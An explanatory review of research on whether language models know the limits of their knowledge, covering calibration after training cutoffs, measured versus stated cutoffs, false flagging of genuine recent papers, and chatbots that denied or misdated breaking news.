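The shortcut of predicting correctness from the year fails on the obscure questions, where it would predict a right answer to all 153 and be wrong about 102. When Kazei tested correctness probes on older questions only, Qwen's probe beat the best classifier based on the question by 3.0 percentage points. On the obscure questions alone, the probe did 2.5 points worse than the classifier. Both differences are within the noise.

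Some models seem to have a signal of this kind. On PopQA, another set of factual questions, the probe for Llama 3.2 3B beat the question-based classifiers by 25 points, while Qwen's beat them by 4. The probe for a larger, 4-billion-parameter Qwen model beat them by only 6, so size doesn't explain the gap. Confidence tests have the same weakness as probes, since a signal that is lower on new questions than on easy old ones may reflect difficulty, the date or a real gap in the model's knowledge.

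### Checking what was in the training data

Researchers usually have to infer from dates what a model has seen. Ye, Kim and colleagues (2026) avoided this in *LUMOS* by using OLMo 2, a family of open models whose developers published the training text. They wrote multiple-choice questions about subjects that appear in the text often or exactly once. For events after March 25, 2025, they used a news quiz called RealTime QA and Wikipedia articles on current events.

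Each model answered repeatedly and judged whether its own answers were correct. The table shows results, in percent, for the largest model (32 billion parameters).

| Measure | Often in training text | Once in training text | RealTime QA | Current events |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 92.2 | 68.2 | 43.6 | 43.8 |
| Agreement among repeated answers | 97.0 | 82.5 | 78.7 | 79.8 |
| Self-judgements that were right | 92.3 | 67.0 | 54.8 | 53.5 |
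| Best score from giving one fixed judgement | 92.2 | 68.2 | 56.4 | 56.2 |
| Normalized token probability | 60.2 | 48.1 | 30.2 | 31.8 |

Ye and colleagues describe the fall in the third row as a collapse of the model's ability to assess itself. The fourth row, calculated from the accuracy figures, suggests a simpler explanation. On the most familiar subjects, 92 percent of the answers are correct, so a model that called every answer correct would score 92 percent. On the new events, calling every answer incorrect would score about 56 percent. The model's own judgements were hardly better than a fixed reply on familiar subjects and slightly worse on new events. The figures therefore show that the model still called too many of its answers correct after the cutoff, when most were wrong, but they don't show that it assessed itself well before then.

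The smallest model, with 7 billion parameters, had the opposite pattern. Its judgements of its own answers were right 28 percent of the time on academic subjects from the training text and 66 percent of the time on current events. The paper calls this overconfidence, but the numbers imply that the model judged nearly all its answers wrong. Most of those judgements were correct on current events because 67 percent of its answers there were wrong.

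In this case, token probability fell by about half between the most familiar subjects and the new events. This drop is a useful warning only if the probability is for the option the model chose, since the probability of the right option would fall along with accuracy anyway. Asking the models to reason step by step made the signal worse. For the 7-billion-parameter model on RealTime QA, the probability rose from 28 to 53 percent, while accuracy fell from 34 to 32 percent.

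Agreement among answers fell much less than accuracy. On new events, the 32-billion-parameter model gave its most common answer about 79 percent of the time but was right only 44 percent of the time. A multiple-choice format may contribute to this gap, because a model can settle on the most plausible option even if it has learned nothing about the event.

The main set of new questions also exaggerates the difference in accuracy. To exclude facts that the models might have learned before the cutoff, Ye and colleagues removed every question that any of the three models had answered correctly in open form, even once in 11 attempts. They acknowledge that this selects for questions the models fail.

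### Genuine papers that look fabricated

A model with no record of something new can also make the opposite error and claim that it doesn't exist. *HALLMARK* (Kim, Brendel and Reizinger, 2026) measured this with academic references. Conferences have begun to screen submissions for fabricated citations, and they could use language models to do this. The researchers gave models a mix of genuine and false bibliography entries and asked which were which. In the main comparison, the models couldn't look anything up.

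Most of the genuine entries in the main set were machine-learning papers from 2021 to 2023. An additional set included 300 genuine papers from 2024 and 2025. GPT-5.1 wrongly flagged 41 percent of the genuine papers in the main set and 76 percent of the recent ones. Eight of the twelve models tested flagged between 60 and 89 percent of the recent papers.

Models with later cutoffs did better. In a May 2026 run, Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrongly flagged 12 percent of the recent papers and Claude Opus 4.7 wrongly flagged 7 percent, almost the same as their rates on older papers. OpenAI's GPT-5.4, whose training data runs to August 2025, made fewer of these errors than GPT-5.1.

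This pattern would be expected if models treat unfamiliar titles as false. But the experiment can't establish that they do, because the models with the latest cutoffs may have the recent papers in their training data. The two Claude models also come from the same company, which may train its models to be more cautious about such accusations. Kim and colleagues tried to separate these explanations by checking whether a model could name a paper's authors from its title. The results for Opus 4.7 were evidence against memorization, but the researchers call this evidence preliminary.

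The exact rates also vary between test dates and prompt wordings. When the researchers repeated the main test in September, Opus 4.7's rate of false accusations rose from 7 to 15 percent, although the model name was the same. In a smaller experiment, rewording the prompt changed a model's rate by 10 to 37 percentage points, but the models' ranking stayed much the same.

Reminding the models of their training cutoff reduced the false accusations, mostly because they declined to judge more of the entries. Declining is reasonable when a paper is newer than the training data, but someone still has to check the reference.

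GPT-5.1 wrongly flagged 48 percent of the genuine papers in the main set when it could search three catalogues, slightly more than when it couldn't. It tended to flag an entry as soon as one catalogue had no match, even though none of the catalogues is complete.

### Facts that have changed

Confidence poses a different problem when a fact has changed, as with Messi's move to Inter Miami. In *The Geometry of Forgetting*, Elbadry, Heakl and colleagues (2026) studied this by testing six open models, with cutoffs from September 2022 to June 2024, on 3,511 questions about heads of government, sports coaches, chairs of organizations and owners. They used an April 2026 copy of Wikidata to identify which facts had changed.

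The study separated wrong answers into outdated ones and invented ones. When asked who coaches Paris Saint-Germain in 2026, Llama-2-7B gave an outdated answer, naming Thomas Tuchel, a former coach. When asked the same about the Croatian club NK Lokomotiva, it made up an answer, naming someone who appears nowhere in the club's record.

Measures of uncertainty were almost useless for detecting changed facts, with AUROCs between 0.49 and 0.57 (0.5 is chance). The researchers tested token entropy, entropy over the meanings of ten sampled answers, and two methods that use the model's activations to estimate whether an answer is true. The result is unsurprising, since nothing in a model's training data marks the old answer as outdated.

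A probe trained specifically on changed facts did much better, with an AUROC of 0.83 to 0.95. The first version scored even higher, partly because it detected the year in the question. Elbadry and colleagues corrected for this by using only questions about years after each model's cutoff. They also tested the probe on facts not used in training.

What the probe detects is less clear. A model's training data can't include changes that hadn't happened yet, but it can include clues that a change was likely, such as how often football clubs replace their coaches or how long someone had held a post. A probe could learn from these clues which kinds of facts tend to become outdated.

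Elbadry and colleagues argue that the probe's scores reflect what each model itself knows. They gave pairs of models the same questions about facts that had changed after one model's cutoff but before the other's. The model with the earlier cutoff got the higher probe score in 97.5 to 99.8 percent of comparisons. But each model had its own probe, trained on labels that depended on that model's cutoff. The probes might therefore give different scores even if both models represented the facts the same way.

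An answer can also have been out of date before the cutoff. *Do Language Models Consistently Encode the Current Year?* (2026) tested small OLMo 2 models on 18 facts that change regularly and found that the age of their answers did not reliably indicate how recent their training data was. A model may name someone who held an office years before its training data ends, so a reader can't tell from the cutoff how outdated a confident answer is.

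### Forecasts and a problem with their scores

Uncertain forecasts can still be useful, so the natural test is calibration. Lukas Nel's *Do Large Language Models Know What They Don't Know?* (2025), which shares its main title with the 2023 paper that introduced SelfAware, introduces KalshiBench, a test of 300 yes-or-no questions from Kalshi, a regulated American exchange where people bet on future events. All closed in October or November 2025, after the stated cutoffs of the five models tested.

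Each model gave an answer and a number from 0 to 100 for the chance that the correct answer was "yes". The prompt included an instruction to be calibrated. The correct answer was "no" for about 60 percent of the questions, so always answering "no" would give about 60 percent accuracy.

| Model | Accuracy | Average confidence | Errors at the highest confidence | "No" answers | Numbers below 50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
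| Claude Opus 4.5 | 69.3% | 73.8% | 20.8% | 191 | 177 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 64.3% | 73.7% | 14.7% | 204 | 42 |
| Kimi-K2 | 67.1% | 79.4% | 31.1% | 211 | 70 |
| GPT-5.2 | 65.3% | 80.1% | 27.7% | 231 | 1 |
| Qwen3-235B | 65.7% | 81.7% | 32.4% | 228 | 117 |

The averages count a number below 50 as confidence in "no", so a 5 counts as 95 percent confidence. "Highest confidence" means above 90 percent. On these measures, all five models were overconfident, by 4 to 16 points on average. Confidence in wrong answers was only 1 to 5 points below the average for all answers, so a model's confidence was little help in spotting its mistakes.

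The paper's headline results, which are much more dramatic, are probably wrong. It reports a calibration error of 0.395 for GPT-5.2 and 0.120 for Claude Opus 4.5, and concludes that extended reasoning makes calibration worse. But the last two columns of the table show that GPT-5.2 answered "no" 231 times and gave a number below 50 only once. It apparently reported its confidence in its own answer, whatever the prompt requested.

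If GPT-5.2 correctly answered "no" with a confidence of 95, the scoring treated this as a 95 percent forecast of "yes", which gives a squared error of 0.90 instead of 0.0025. The paper also gives GPT-5.2's accuracy at the highest confidence as 34 percent in one place, but in another it gives an error rate of 28 percent, which implies an accuracy of 72 percent.

Claude Opus 4.5 mostly gave numbers below 50 with its "no" answers, as the prompt required. Its much better calibration score may therefore reflect how well it followed the instructions, and so may the finding that only Claude beat a constant forecast of the base rate. KalshiBench also has no comparable questions from before the cutoff, so it can't show whether confidence fell afterward.

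### Does adding news improve a forecast?

Recent news should help if the problem is a lack of information. Karkar and Chopra (2026), in *Future Is Unevenly Distributed*, tested this on 150 prediction-market questions from January to July 2025. Four models forecast each question with no news and then with up to ten news extracts from before the question was created.

The effect depended on the subject. Averaged over the four models, accuracy rose from 47 to 59 percent in finance and from 52 to 59 in sports, but fell from 63 to 49 in entertainment and from 68 to 58 in technology. Each subject had only 25 questions, so a single answer changes a model's accuracy by 4 points.

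The calibration results need the same caution as KalshiBench's. For geopolitics without news, GPT-4.1 had an accuracy of 88 percent and a Brier score of 0.40. If its numbers had been chances of "yes" that matched its answers, each right answer could add at most 0.25 to the squared error and each wrong one at most 1. The highest possible score would then be

$$0.88 \times 0.25 + 0.12 \times 1 = 0.34$$

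The numbers must therefore have meant something else in at least some cases. The paper's examples also suggest this, since one "no" has a confidence of 0.34 and another has 0.85. GPT-5's scores contain no impossible values of this kind, so they are somewhat safer to rely on.

| Subject | GPT-5's accuracy, without → with news | Brier score | Expected calibration error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Entertainment | 52% → 56% | 0.24 → 0.27 | 0.20 → 0.25 |
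| Finance | 56% → 60% | 0.26 → 0.23 | 0.20 → 0.14 |
| Geopolitics | 84% → 84% | 0.14 → 0.13 | 0.09 → 0.16 |
| Politics | 64% → 72% | 0.21 → 0.18 | 0.17 → 0.12 |
| Sports | 52% → 56% | 0.28 → 0.23 | 0.26 → 0.25 |
| Technology | 68% → 68% | 0.24 → 0.23 | 0.23 → 0.30 |

GPT-5 was slightly more accurate overall when given news, but its calibration improved in three subjects and got worse in three. With so few questions, these differences could easily be due to chance.

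In two examples, a model changed a correct answer to a wrong one after reading news. Without news, it correctly said "no" with a confidence of 0.85 when asked whether American tariffs on China would exceed 150 percent by the end of June. After reading headlines that called such a rise likely, it said "yes" with a confidence of 0.65. The other question was whether applications to MATS, an academic program, would open in March. The news extracts were about the Mid-America Trucking Show, but the model's confidence did not reflect this mismatch.

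Karkar and Chopra also describe a forecast about the S&P 500 as overconfident. After reading about record highs, the model switched its answer from "no" to "yes" with a confidence of only 0.54, close to a coin toss. The answer was wrong, but the low confidence reflected the uncertainty quite well.

### Few studies follow confidence over time

Most of these experiments compare one block of older questions with one block of newer ones, so they can't show whether confidence drops sharply at the cutoff, declines gradually before it or stays level. Telling these apart would require similar questions from every month and a separate count of refusals, since fluent refusals can make average confidence look stable.

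Very few studies seem to measure stated confidence month by month, and the closest ones measure other things, such as accuracy. *Are LLMs Prescient?* (2024) generated forecasting questions from daily news and found that models' accuracy declined fairly smoothly between January 2020 and December 2024. The decline began before the models' cutoffs, perhaps because the training data contains little about the last months before a cutoff. If so, the effective cutoff is earlier than the stated one.

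*LLMs Don't Know What They Know* (2026) addresses the question more directly, using financial facts grouped into half-year periods from 2021 onwards. For each period, it records how often a model claims to know the facts and how often it does know them, but it records these claims rather than probabilities.

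## Do models know where their own knowledge ends?

Suppose that in October 2026 someone asks a chatbot who won an election in May. To reply that the event is too recent, the model needs a rough idea of when its training data ends. If the question is about "last week's election", the model also needs today's date. The training text has no label marking its end, so a model must get these dates from what its developer taught it about itself, from the prompt, or from a failure to recall anything after a certain point.

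Before researchers can check a model's idea of its cutoff, they need their own measurement of where its knowledge ends.

### How researchers measure an effective cutoff

Cheng, Marone and colleagues (2024), in *Dated Data*, defined a model's effective cutoff for a source, such as Wikipedia, as the date of the version that the model matches best. They collected monthly versions of about 5,000 heavily edited Wikipedia articles from April 2016 to April 2023 and measured each model's perplexity on the opening of every version. Perplexity measures how badly a model predicts a text of *T* tokens:

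$$\text{perplexity} = \exp\left(-\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\log p(y_t \mid y_{<t})\right)$$

A model that gave every token a probability of one quarter would have a perplexity of 4. Familiar text has lower perplexity, so the month whose text has the lowest average perplexity is the estimated cutoff.

Pythia and other models trained on the Pile, an open dataset, had their lowest perplexity on Wikipedia versions from March 2020, the date of the Pile's copy of Wikipedia. RedPajama's training data included a copy from March 2023, but its perplexity was lowest on versions from mid-2019. Cheng and colleagues searched that data and found that over 80 percent of its Wikipedia articles were versions from before 2023. Web crawls pick up many old copies of pages, and deduplication software misses copies with small differences.

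This method shows which version of a text dominates the training data, but that version may be older than the model's latest information. A model could predict the 2019 wording of an article best and still correctly name the winner of a 2022 election.

Questions about dated events test that more directly. *LLMLagBench* has 1,713 of them, about seven for each week of news from 2021 to 2025. It excludes questions that a model could answer without having seen the news, such as the date of a holiday. A language model grades each reply from 0 to 2, and an algorithm searches for dates where the average score changes abruptly. *HindsightBench* (Jia, 2026) combines questions about past outcomes with decision tasks in which the prompt reveals, hides or changes the date.

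### One model can have several cutoffs

LLMLagBench found two drops in the average score of Claude Sonnet 4, which Anthropic released in May 2025. The score fell from 1.25 to 0.93 in February 2023 and then to 0.05 in December 2024, close to Anthropic's stated cutoff of January 2025. The paper suggests that the earlier drop might mark the end of one training phase, with a smaller amount of newer text added later.

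The paper's other results make this explanation doubtful. Eleven of the 35 models, from nine companies, have their first drop between February 19 and 26, 2023. Nine companies are unlikely to have ended a training phase in the same week. The questions may have become harder at that point, or the web text that all the companies use may have changed.

*FinCutBench* (Li, Wan and colleagues, 2026) is a newer test that covers models released up to October 2026. For each month from January 2023 to September 2026, it has 200 multiple-choice questions about economic policy, industries and market prices in China and the United States. The researchers fit each model's monthly accuracy with a line that starts flat at a high level, declines steadily, and then stays flat at a low level. They take the first month at the low level as the boundary, and repeat the procedure on 1,000 random resamples of the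 questions. The last column of the table gives the range of the middle 90 percent of the resulting dates.

| Model | Developer's stated cutoff | Measured boundary | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | April 30, 2026 | June 2026 | June 2026 only |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | February 16, 2026 | June 2026 | March to June 2026 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | March 2026 | March 2026 | March to June 2026 |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | June 2026 | June 2026 | March to July 2026 |
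| Claude Haiku 4.5 | February 2025 | February 2025 | July 2024 to April 2025 |

A model with no information from after April 30 should reach its low level in May. Astra reached it in June, so it probably had some information from May. Sol's boundary is further from its stated date, but the range includes March, which is about when the low level should begin if the stated date is correct.

The measured knowledge cutoff of Claude Haiku 5.5 matches its stated one, but no single month describes it well. Accuracy began to fall in October 2025 and took eight months to reach the low level. The boundary was March 2026 for questions about market prices over time and August 2026 for questions about the economy and policy, so a model like this can be accurate on one subject and out of date on another for the same month.

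### Why a published cutoff is a poor test boundary

Many studies of post-cutoff questions, including some in the previous section, rely on the developer's published cutoff date to separate old events from new ones. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (Paleka, Goel and colleagues, 2025) explains why this is risky. Developers publish the date to tell users when answers may become unreliable, and don't guarantee that the model has seen nothing later. The date may apply only to the main body of training text, while the human feedback that developers collect afterwards can contain newer facts.

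A system prompt can give a model information from after its knowledge cutoff. Anthropic's chatbot reportedly had one that mentioned Donald Trump's inauguration in January 2025, although the model's cutoff was November 2024.

Paleka and colleagues recommend using only events from after the model's release, or at least leaving a margin of a few months after the stated cutoff. The difference between these two rules is shrinking as developers release models sooner after their cutoffs. Astra came out about four months after its stated cutoff, so a margin of a few months ends close to its release.

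A cutoff set too early or too late can distort a comparison of confidence before and after it. If a model has learned about events after its stated cutoff, some of its confident answers to "post-cutoff" questions are justified. If its knowledge fades before the stated cutoff, it also lacks the facts for some of the "older" questions, and the test will understate how much its confidence changes when facts are missing.

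### Models often give too early a date for themselves

The simplest way to get a model's stated cutoff is to ask for it. *LLMLagBench* lists the replies alongside the measured dates. Of the 34 models with a measurable boundary, 20 gave a date earlier than the latest boundary the test detected, and nine gave a later date.

Some models state a cutoff that is far from the measured one. OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-120b gave September 2021, two years before its measured boundary. OpenChat 3.5, an unrelated open model, gave the same date. September 2021 is the published cutoff of GPT-3.5, the model behind the first version of ChatGPT. Both models may have learned the date from ChatGPT replies in their training text, though the study doesn't test this.

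A model could be wrong about the date and still decline questions about recent events because it can't recall them. The test's prompt instructed each model to write "I don't know" if it didn't know. The paper concludes that smaller models are less likely to give that answer after their cutoffs, and its comparison of two Gemma 3 models supports that. The 27-billion-parameter version refused 46 percent of the questions after its last boundary, more than three times the rate of the 4-billion-parameter version.

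Other models in the test don't fit the rule. Llama 3.1 8B refused 81 percent and Ministral 8B refused 92 percent, while the much larger gpt-oss-120b refused only 32 percent. Ministral's refusals were a poor sign that a question was too recent, because it refused 80 percent of questions over the whole period.

### GPT-5 knows more than it claims

*LLMs Don't Know What They Know* compares, fact by fact, what a model knows with what it claims to know. Its authors work on backtesting, which means testing a forecasting method on past events. A backtest is worthless if the model remembers the outcomes, so researchers want to be able to trust a model that claims not to know them.

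The FinDendro test uses 2,226 facts about the United States from 1999 to 2026: monthly economic figures, month-end share prices and Federal Reserve interest-rate decisions. The model first picks a value from a short list. In a separate prompt, each value appears in two options, one with the words "I know this value" and one with "I do not know this value" followed by a guess. The model picks one option.

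A model could often be right by repeating the previous month's figure, so the researchers measured accuracy only on numerical facts where that strategy fails. For the Federal Reserve, where "unchanged" is correct in 78 percent of months, they weighted the three possible outcomes equally. This left 1,340 facts, on which guessing would score about 27 percent. The table shows results in percent. The second column covers all 2,226 facts, so its difference from the first is approximate.

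| Model | Right | Claimed to know | Right when it claimed to know | Right when it denied knowing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 76 | 38 | 95 | 61 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 54 | 28 | 65 | 48 |
| GPT-4o | 50 | 20 | 83 | 34 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 43 | 48 | 58 | 29 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 37 | 69 | 40 | 30 |
| Qwen3-8B | 36 | 71 | 38 | 31 |

Every model was more accurate on the facts it claimed to know than on those it denied knowing, so the claims are somewhat informative. GPT-5's accuracy was 95 percent on the first group and 61 percent on the second, but part of that difference is because it said it knew none of the most recent facts. Among facts from the same period, the difference was 18 points for GPT-5, 39 for GPT-4o and 8 for DeepSeek-V3.2.

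GPT-5's denials were a reliable sign of missing knowledge only for recent facts. Its measured knowledge ends in the third quarter of 2024. It denied knowing any of the 231 facts from after that and got 33 percent of them right, not far above guessing. But it also denied knowing 46 percent of the 1,109 earlier facts, and it got 75 percent of those right. These earlier facts accounted for more than two thirds of its denials.

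Share prices account for much of the gap between knowledge and claimed knowledge. GPT-5 picked the right price 59 percent of the time but claimed to know it only 5 percent of the time. In one example, it denied knowing Intel's share price at the end of January 2021, then correctly guessed $55.51.

Some of these denials are reasonable, although the paper treats them as failures of self-knowledge. Someone who remembers roughly what a share cost could pick the right price out of four and still honestly say that they didn't know it. GPT-5 was right 95 percent of the time when it claimed to know and 75 percent of the time when it denied knowing an earlier fact, which suggests that it claims knowledge only when nearly certain. The test let it answer only that it knew or didn't know, whereas asking for a probability would have shown whether it recognized its 75 percent chance of being right. Whether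 the denials are reasonable doesn't matter for a backtest, because removing the facts that GPT-5 claims to know still leaves many outcomes that it can recall.

### Llama's claims outlast its knowledge

The Qwen models in the table made the opposite error. They claimed to know roughly 70 percent of the facts but scored little better than guessing. Llama-3.3-70B shows the same error over time.

To find where knowledge ends, the researchers took each model's accuracy *B* on facts from 2015 to 2020 and the accuracy *C* expected from guessing, and set a threshold halfway between them:

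$$\text{threshold} = C + \tfrac{1}{2}(B - C)$$

A model's knowledge ends in the last quarter in which its accuracy, averaged over two quarters, stays above a threshold. For a model that got 67 percent of the earlier facts right, the threshold would be 47 percent. The end of the model's claims to knowledge is the last quarter for which it claims knowledge at least half as often as it did for 2015 to 2020.

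| Model | Knowledge ends | Claims end | Model's own answer | Developer's date |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | Q3 2024 | Q3 2024 | October 2024 | September 2024 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | Q3 2024 | Q4 2024 | July 2024 | none |
| GPT-4o | Q1 2023 | Q2 2023 | October 2023 | October 2023 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | Q2 2021 | Q1 2023 | December 2023 | December 2023 |

Llama's accuracy fell to the level of guessing after mid-2021, but it still claimed to know facts from as late as early 2023. When asked for its cutoff, it gave its developer's stated cutoff date, which is ten quarters after its measured knowledge ends. GPT-5's claims stopped in the same quarter as its knowledge, so they were a good guide to where its knowledge ends, even though they did not reliably show which earlier facts it knew.

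The gap depends partly on the threshold. Lowering the threshold from halfway to one third of the way up leaves Llama's gap at six or seven quarters but increases GPT-4o's from one quarter to six.

Llama's boundary also depends on what the test covers. LLMLagBench, which uses news events, found drops in the same model's knowledge in February and September 2023, about two years later than FinDendro's date. A model may learn the main news of 2022 without learning that year's monthly exchange rates. Llama's claims ended at about the time its knowledge of news first dropped, so they may have depended on its general knowledge of the period rather than on whether it had learned the particular number.

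### What a date in the prompt changes

Developers often put today's date in the system prompt, and researchers who run backtests sometimes tell a model to answer as if it were a past date. FinDendro told each model to assume it was the last day of the month before the one in question. With this instruction, the rate at which GPT-5 claimed to already know the outcome fell from 39 to 1 percent, while its accuracy hardly changed, from 76 to 75 percent. Llama's rate of such claims fell from 63 percent to zero with no change in accuracy, but DeepSeek-V3.2's rose from 37 to 46 percent.

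When GPT-5 denied knowing the outcome, it may have been following the instruction to answer as it would have on the earlier date, when nobody knew the outcome. But it then got 82 percent of its "predictions" right for the period it knew about and only 39 percent right for the period after. Someone who saw only the first figure would greatly overestimate its skill at forecasting.

Changing the cutoff in the prompt may also change which questions a model answers. Paleka and colleagues asked an August 2024 version of GPT-4o when President Biden met Xi Jinping in 2023, and it replied that there was no public record of a meeting. After they added a system prompt that gave its cutoff as November 2023, one month later than the official date, it correctly answered November 15. The model's training data may have covered the meeting, and it may have declined to answer because of the cutoff date it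 had learned as its own. But newspapers were already discussing a November visit in October, and the researchers acknowledge that the model could have guessed the day.

A model with no date in its prompt has to rely on its training for the current year. *Do Language Models Consistently Encode the Current Year?* tested this by asking models for the year and by looking at verb tense, since a model tends to continue "In 1960 there" with "was" and "In 2040 there" with "will". The year implied by the model's grammar was the first one in which present and future verbs were more probable than past ones.

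In 13 models not yet trained to follow instructions, the year implied by the models' grammar was a fairly good estimate of when their training data ended, falling within about ten months of it on average. The perplexity method was off by 2.7 years, though it was designed to find the best-matching version of Wikipedia, which can be much older than the newest training text.

Their answers to the direct question didn't reflect it. The OLMo 2 model with 1 billion parameters gave years that averaged 2011 and varied widely with the wording of the question. After training on example conversations, it answered 2023 every time. When the researchers shifted all the years in those conversations by a fixed number, the answer shifted by almost exactly as much. The model gives the most common year in its later training as the current year, which is already out of date when people start to use the model.

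The researchers then put "The current year is" and a target year in the system prompt, for each of the 351 years from 1900 to 2250. A version of the model that had seen such prompts in training gave the target year 94.6 percent of the time when asked what year it was. The year implied by its verbs matched the target only 1.7 percent of the time and always fell between 2019 and 2030. Among newer open models, Qwen3.5-9B repeated the target year every time, but its verbs matched only about 1 percent of the time. Qwen3.5-27B's verbs matched most often, at 53 percent.

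Most of these targets are far from any date a developer would put in a prompt. Developers usually need to move a model forward by only a year or two, and small shifts may work better. The small OLMo 2 model used verbs that fitted 2029 when the prompt gave the year as 2029, but its verbs implied 2024 when the prompt gave the year as 2041. A model that correctly repeats the date from its prompt may therefore still write about last year's events as if they hadn't happened yet.

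## Do chatbots with web search say when the news is missing?

A model can report last week's news only if something supplies it. Most chatbots can therefore search the web and add what they find to the prompt before the model replies, a method called retrieval-augmented generation. If the search works, the knowledge cutoff matters much less. If the chatbot doesn't search or finds nothing useful, the user needs to know that the answer rests on old information. When a search for breaking news finds nothing, the honest reply is "I found no reports of this" rather than "this didn't happen".

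### The capture of Nicolás Maduro

On January 3, 2026, US forces attacked Caracas and captured Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro. Within hours, Brian Barrett, executive editor of the technology magazine Wired, asked chatbots about it. ChatGPT replied, "The United States has not invaded Venezuela, and Nicolás Maduro has not been captured." It attributed the confusion to sensational headlines and misinformation on social media. Perplexity, an AI search product, also rejected the question's premise and said such claims probably came from misinformation. Google's chatbot and Anthropic's Claude didn't make this mistake.

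*La IA falla con Venezuela* (2026), a report in the Spanish newspaper Levante-EMV, describes other users who saw ChatGPT deny the attack for most of the day and dismiss screenshots of the news as fakes or rumors. About 24 hours later, ChatGPT was reporting the attack normally. These accounts come from forum posts, so they don't show what share of people got a false denial.

Wired treated the errors as expected behavior for models with a knowledge cutoff, which was September 2024 for the version of ChatGPT it used. Gary Marcus, a prominent critic of language models, argues similarly in *Why ChatGPT can’t be trusted with breaking news* that they are stuck in the past because they learn correlations between words and have no stable model of the world that they can revise. He also believes that companies employ large numbers of people to fix such errors one at a time, because the problem had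 gone when he tried ChatGPT a couple of hours later. He gives no direct evidence of a fix, and the problem could also have gone because the later attempt happened to trigger a web search.

Columbia Journalism Review's *AI Chatbots Can Search the Web* (2026) suggests that ChatGPT may have failed Wired's test because it hadn't searched the web. When researchers at Columbia University's Tow Center for Digital Journalism gave it the same prompt on January 5, it searched and answered correctly, and OpenAI is unlikely to have retrained the model in two days. The cutoff can't explain why some products failed and others didn't, because every language model has one.

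Searches cost money and slow the reply, so an automatic system decides which questions need a search. Companies don't disclose how these systems work. A Perplexity spokesperson told Wired that the company's system had flagged the question as likely fraud, which led it to spend less computing power on the answer. The retest isn't conclusive, because two more days of news coverage also made the event easier to find.

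Chatbots can also fail after finding the news. In a test that Republic World (2026) published on January 5, ChatGPT drew on news articles about the capture but still treated the reports as speculative. Gemini, Grok and Perplexity confirmed the capture.

The model told users that the news was false because it treated the lack of any record as evidence of fabrication, as GPT-5.1 did with genuine recent papers. Even without a search, the model could have given the date of its information instead.

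Perplexity's reply gave a clue by describing Maduro as president "as of late 2025", but it stated without any date that there had been no invasion. Columbia Journalism Review is therefore too generous in calling the answer technically accurate because of the date. Many readers would also miss so small a clue. The second International AI Safety Report found that people follow bad advice from automated systems partly because they overlook signs of error, according to Computer Weekly's *Large language models provide unreliable answers about public services*.

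### The same 22 questions every day

Full Fact's *Wrong on Sunday, right on Monday* covers more ordinary questions, such as whether voters need identification. The British fact-checking charity put the same 22 questions to leading chatbots every day for ten weeks in 2026. The chatbots were ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini, Grok and DeepSeek, according to TRT Haber's *Beş yapay zeka sohbet botu doğruluk testine tabi tutuldu*, a Turkish news report. If all five answered every question each day, there would be 7,700 replies.

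Full Fact's staff graded replies by hand for factuality, transparency, timeliness, consistency and civic responsibility. Transparency includes admitting uncertainty, and timeliness includes recognizing that the model's knowledge may be out of date.

The chatbots answered many of the questions accurately, and none repeated the central false claims about the more sensitive topics. But they sometimes presented outdated information as current. TRT Haber gives several examples:

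- On September 15, DeepSeek named Keir Starmer as prime minister, although Andy Burnham had replaced him in July.
- Several chatbots were asked when England last won a major football trophy. On some days they correctly answered 2025, when the women's team won the European Championship, and on others they answered 2022.
- Gemini and Claude sometimes gave £8.86 as the weekly payment to asylum seekers, a rate that £9.95 had replaced in June 2025.

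Only the first of these mistakes concerns recent news. The other two concern facts that were about a year old, so a search should have found them easily.

In another case, Gemini had fresh data but miscalculated. When asked how many migrants had arrived by small boat in the first half of 2026, it answered 12,210. Full Fact worked out that Gemini had subtracted July's 2,316 arrivals from the total of 14,526 up to August 1, so the result wrongly included August 1. No information was missing, but a reader would have wanted to know that the figure was Gemini's own calculation and not an official statistic.

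Chris Morris, Full Fact's chief executive, says that answers come in the same confident tone whether they are right, out of date or about something that hasn't happened yet. Someone who asked the football question only once would have seen a confident "2022" and missed the useful warning that answers on different days disagreed.

These examples can't show how often a wrong answer came with a warning. A low grade for transparency wouldn't show it either, because that criterion also covers citing good sources and separating fact from opinion.

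Chatbots can make errors of this kind even when accurate coverage exists. In a separate test, Full Fact (2026) asked chatbots about fake images and false claims circulating online. Several gave misinformation both before and after Full Fact published its own articles on the subject.

### Do search tools decline when they can't find an article?

The Tow Center had already tested this in March 2025, for Columbia Journalism Review's *AI Search Has a Citation Problem*. The researchers took ten articles from each of 20 news publishers and gave an excerpt from each article to eight search tools: ChatGPT Search, Perplexity, Perplexity Pro, DeepSeek Search, Microsoft's Copilot, Grok-2, Grok-3 and Gemini. In each of the 1,600 queries, the tool had to identify the article's headline, publisher, date and web address.

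The researchers chose excerpts for which a Google search returned the original article among its first three results, so the information was available on the web. Some of the publishers block the programs that AI companies use to collect pages, but a tool that couldn't reach an article should have told the user so.

The tools were generally bad at declining questions they couldn't answer, and tended to give wrong or speculative answers instead. Some invented links. The paid products gave more confidently wrong answers than the free ones, which suggests that paying users didn't get better warnings. This may be because the paid products declined less often, like the imaginary "bold" model described earlier, rather than because they had less information.

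This test is now old, and identifying an excerpt is an unusual task, but each query had one checkable answer and the chatbots could always decline.

### Polished answers with errors in them

A larger study from May 2026 covers more typical questions. The startup Forum AI asked ChatGPT, Gemini, Claude and Grok more than 3,100 questions about the news. The Straits Times' *Chatbots struggle with news accuracy and sourcing ahead of US midterms* reports that nearly 36 percent of the answers about elections contained at least one factual error, as did nearly 52 percent of Grok's.

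Forum AI also found that the most professional-looking answers, with the strongest-looking citations, were the most likely to contain factual errors. If so, a reader who trusts an answer because it looks well sourced may be choosing the worse ones. But there may be a simpler explanation. Polished answers are often longer, and a longer answer has more chances to contain a mistake. If each of *n* claims has an independent probability *e* of being wrong, then

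$$P(\text{at least one error}) = 1 - (1-e)^n$$

If each claim has a 3 percent chance of being wrong regardless of the answer's length, an answer with five claims has a 14 percent chance of containing an error, and one with twenty has a 46 percent chance.

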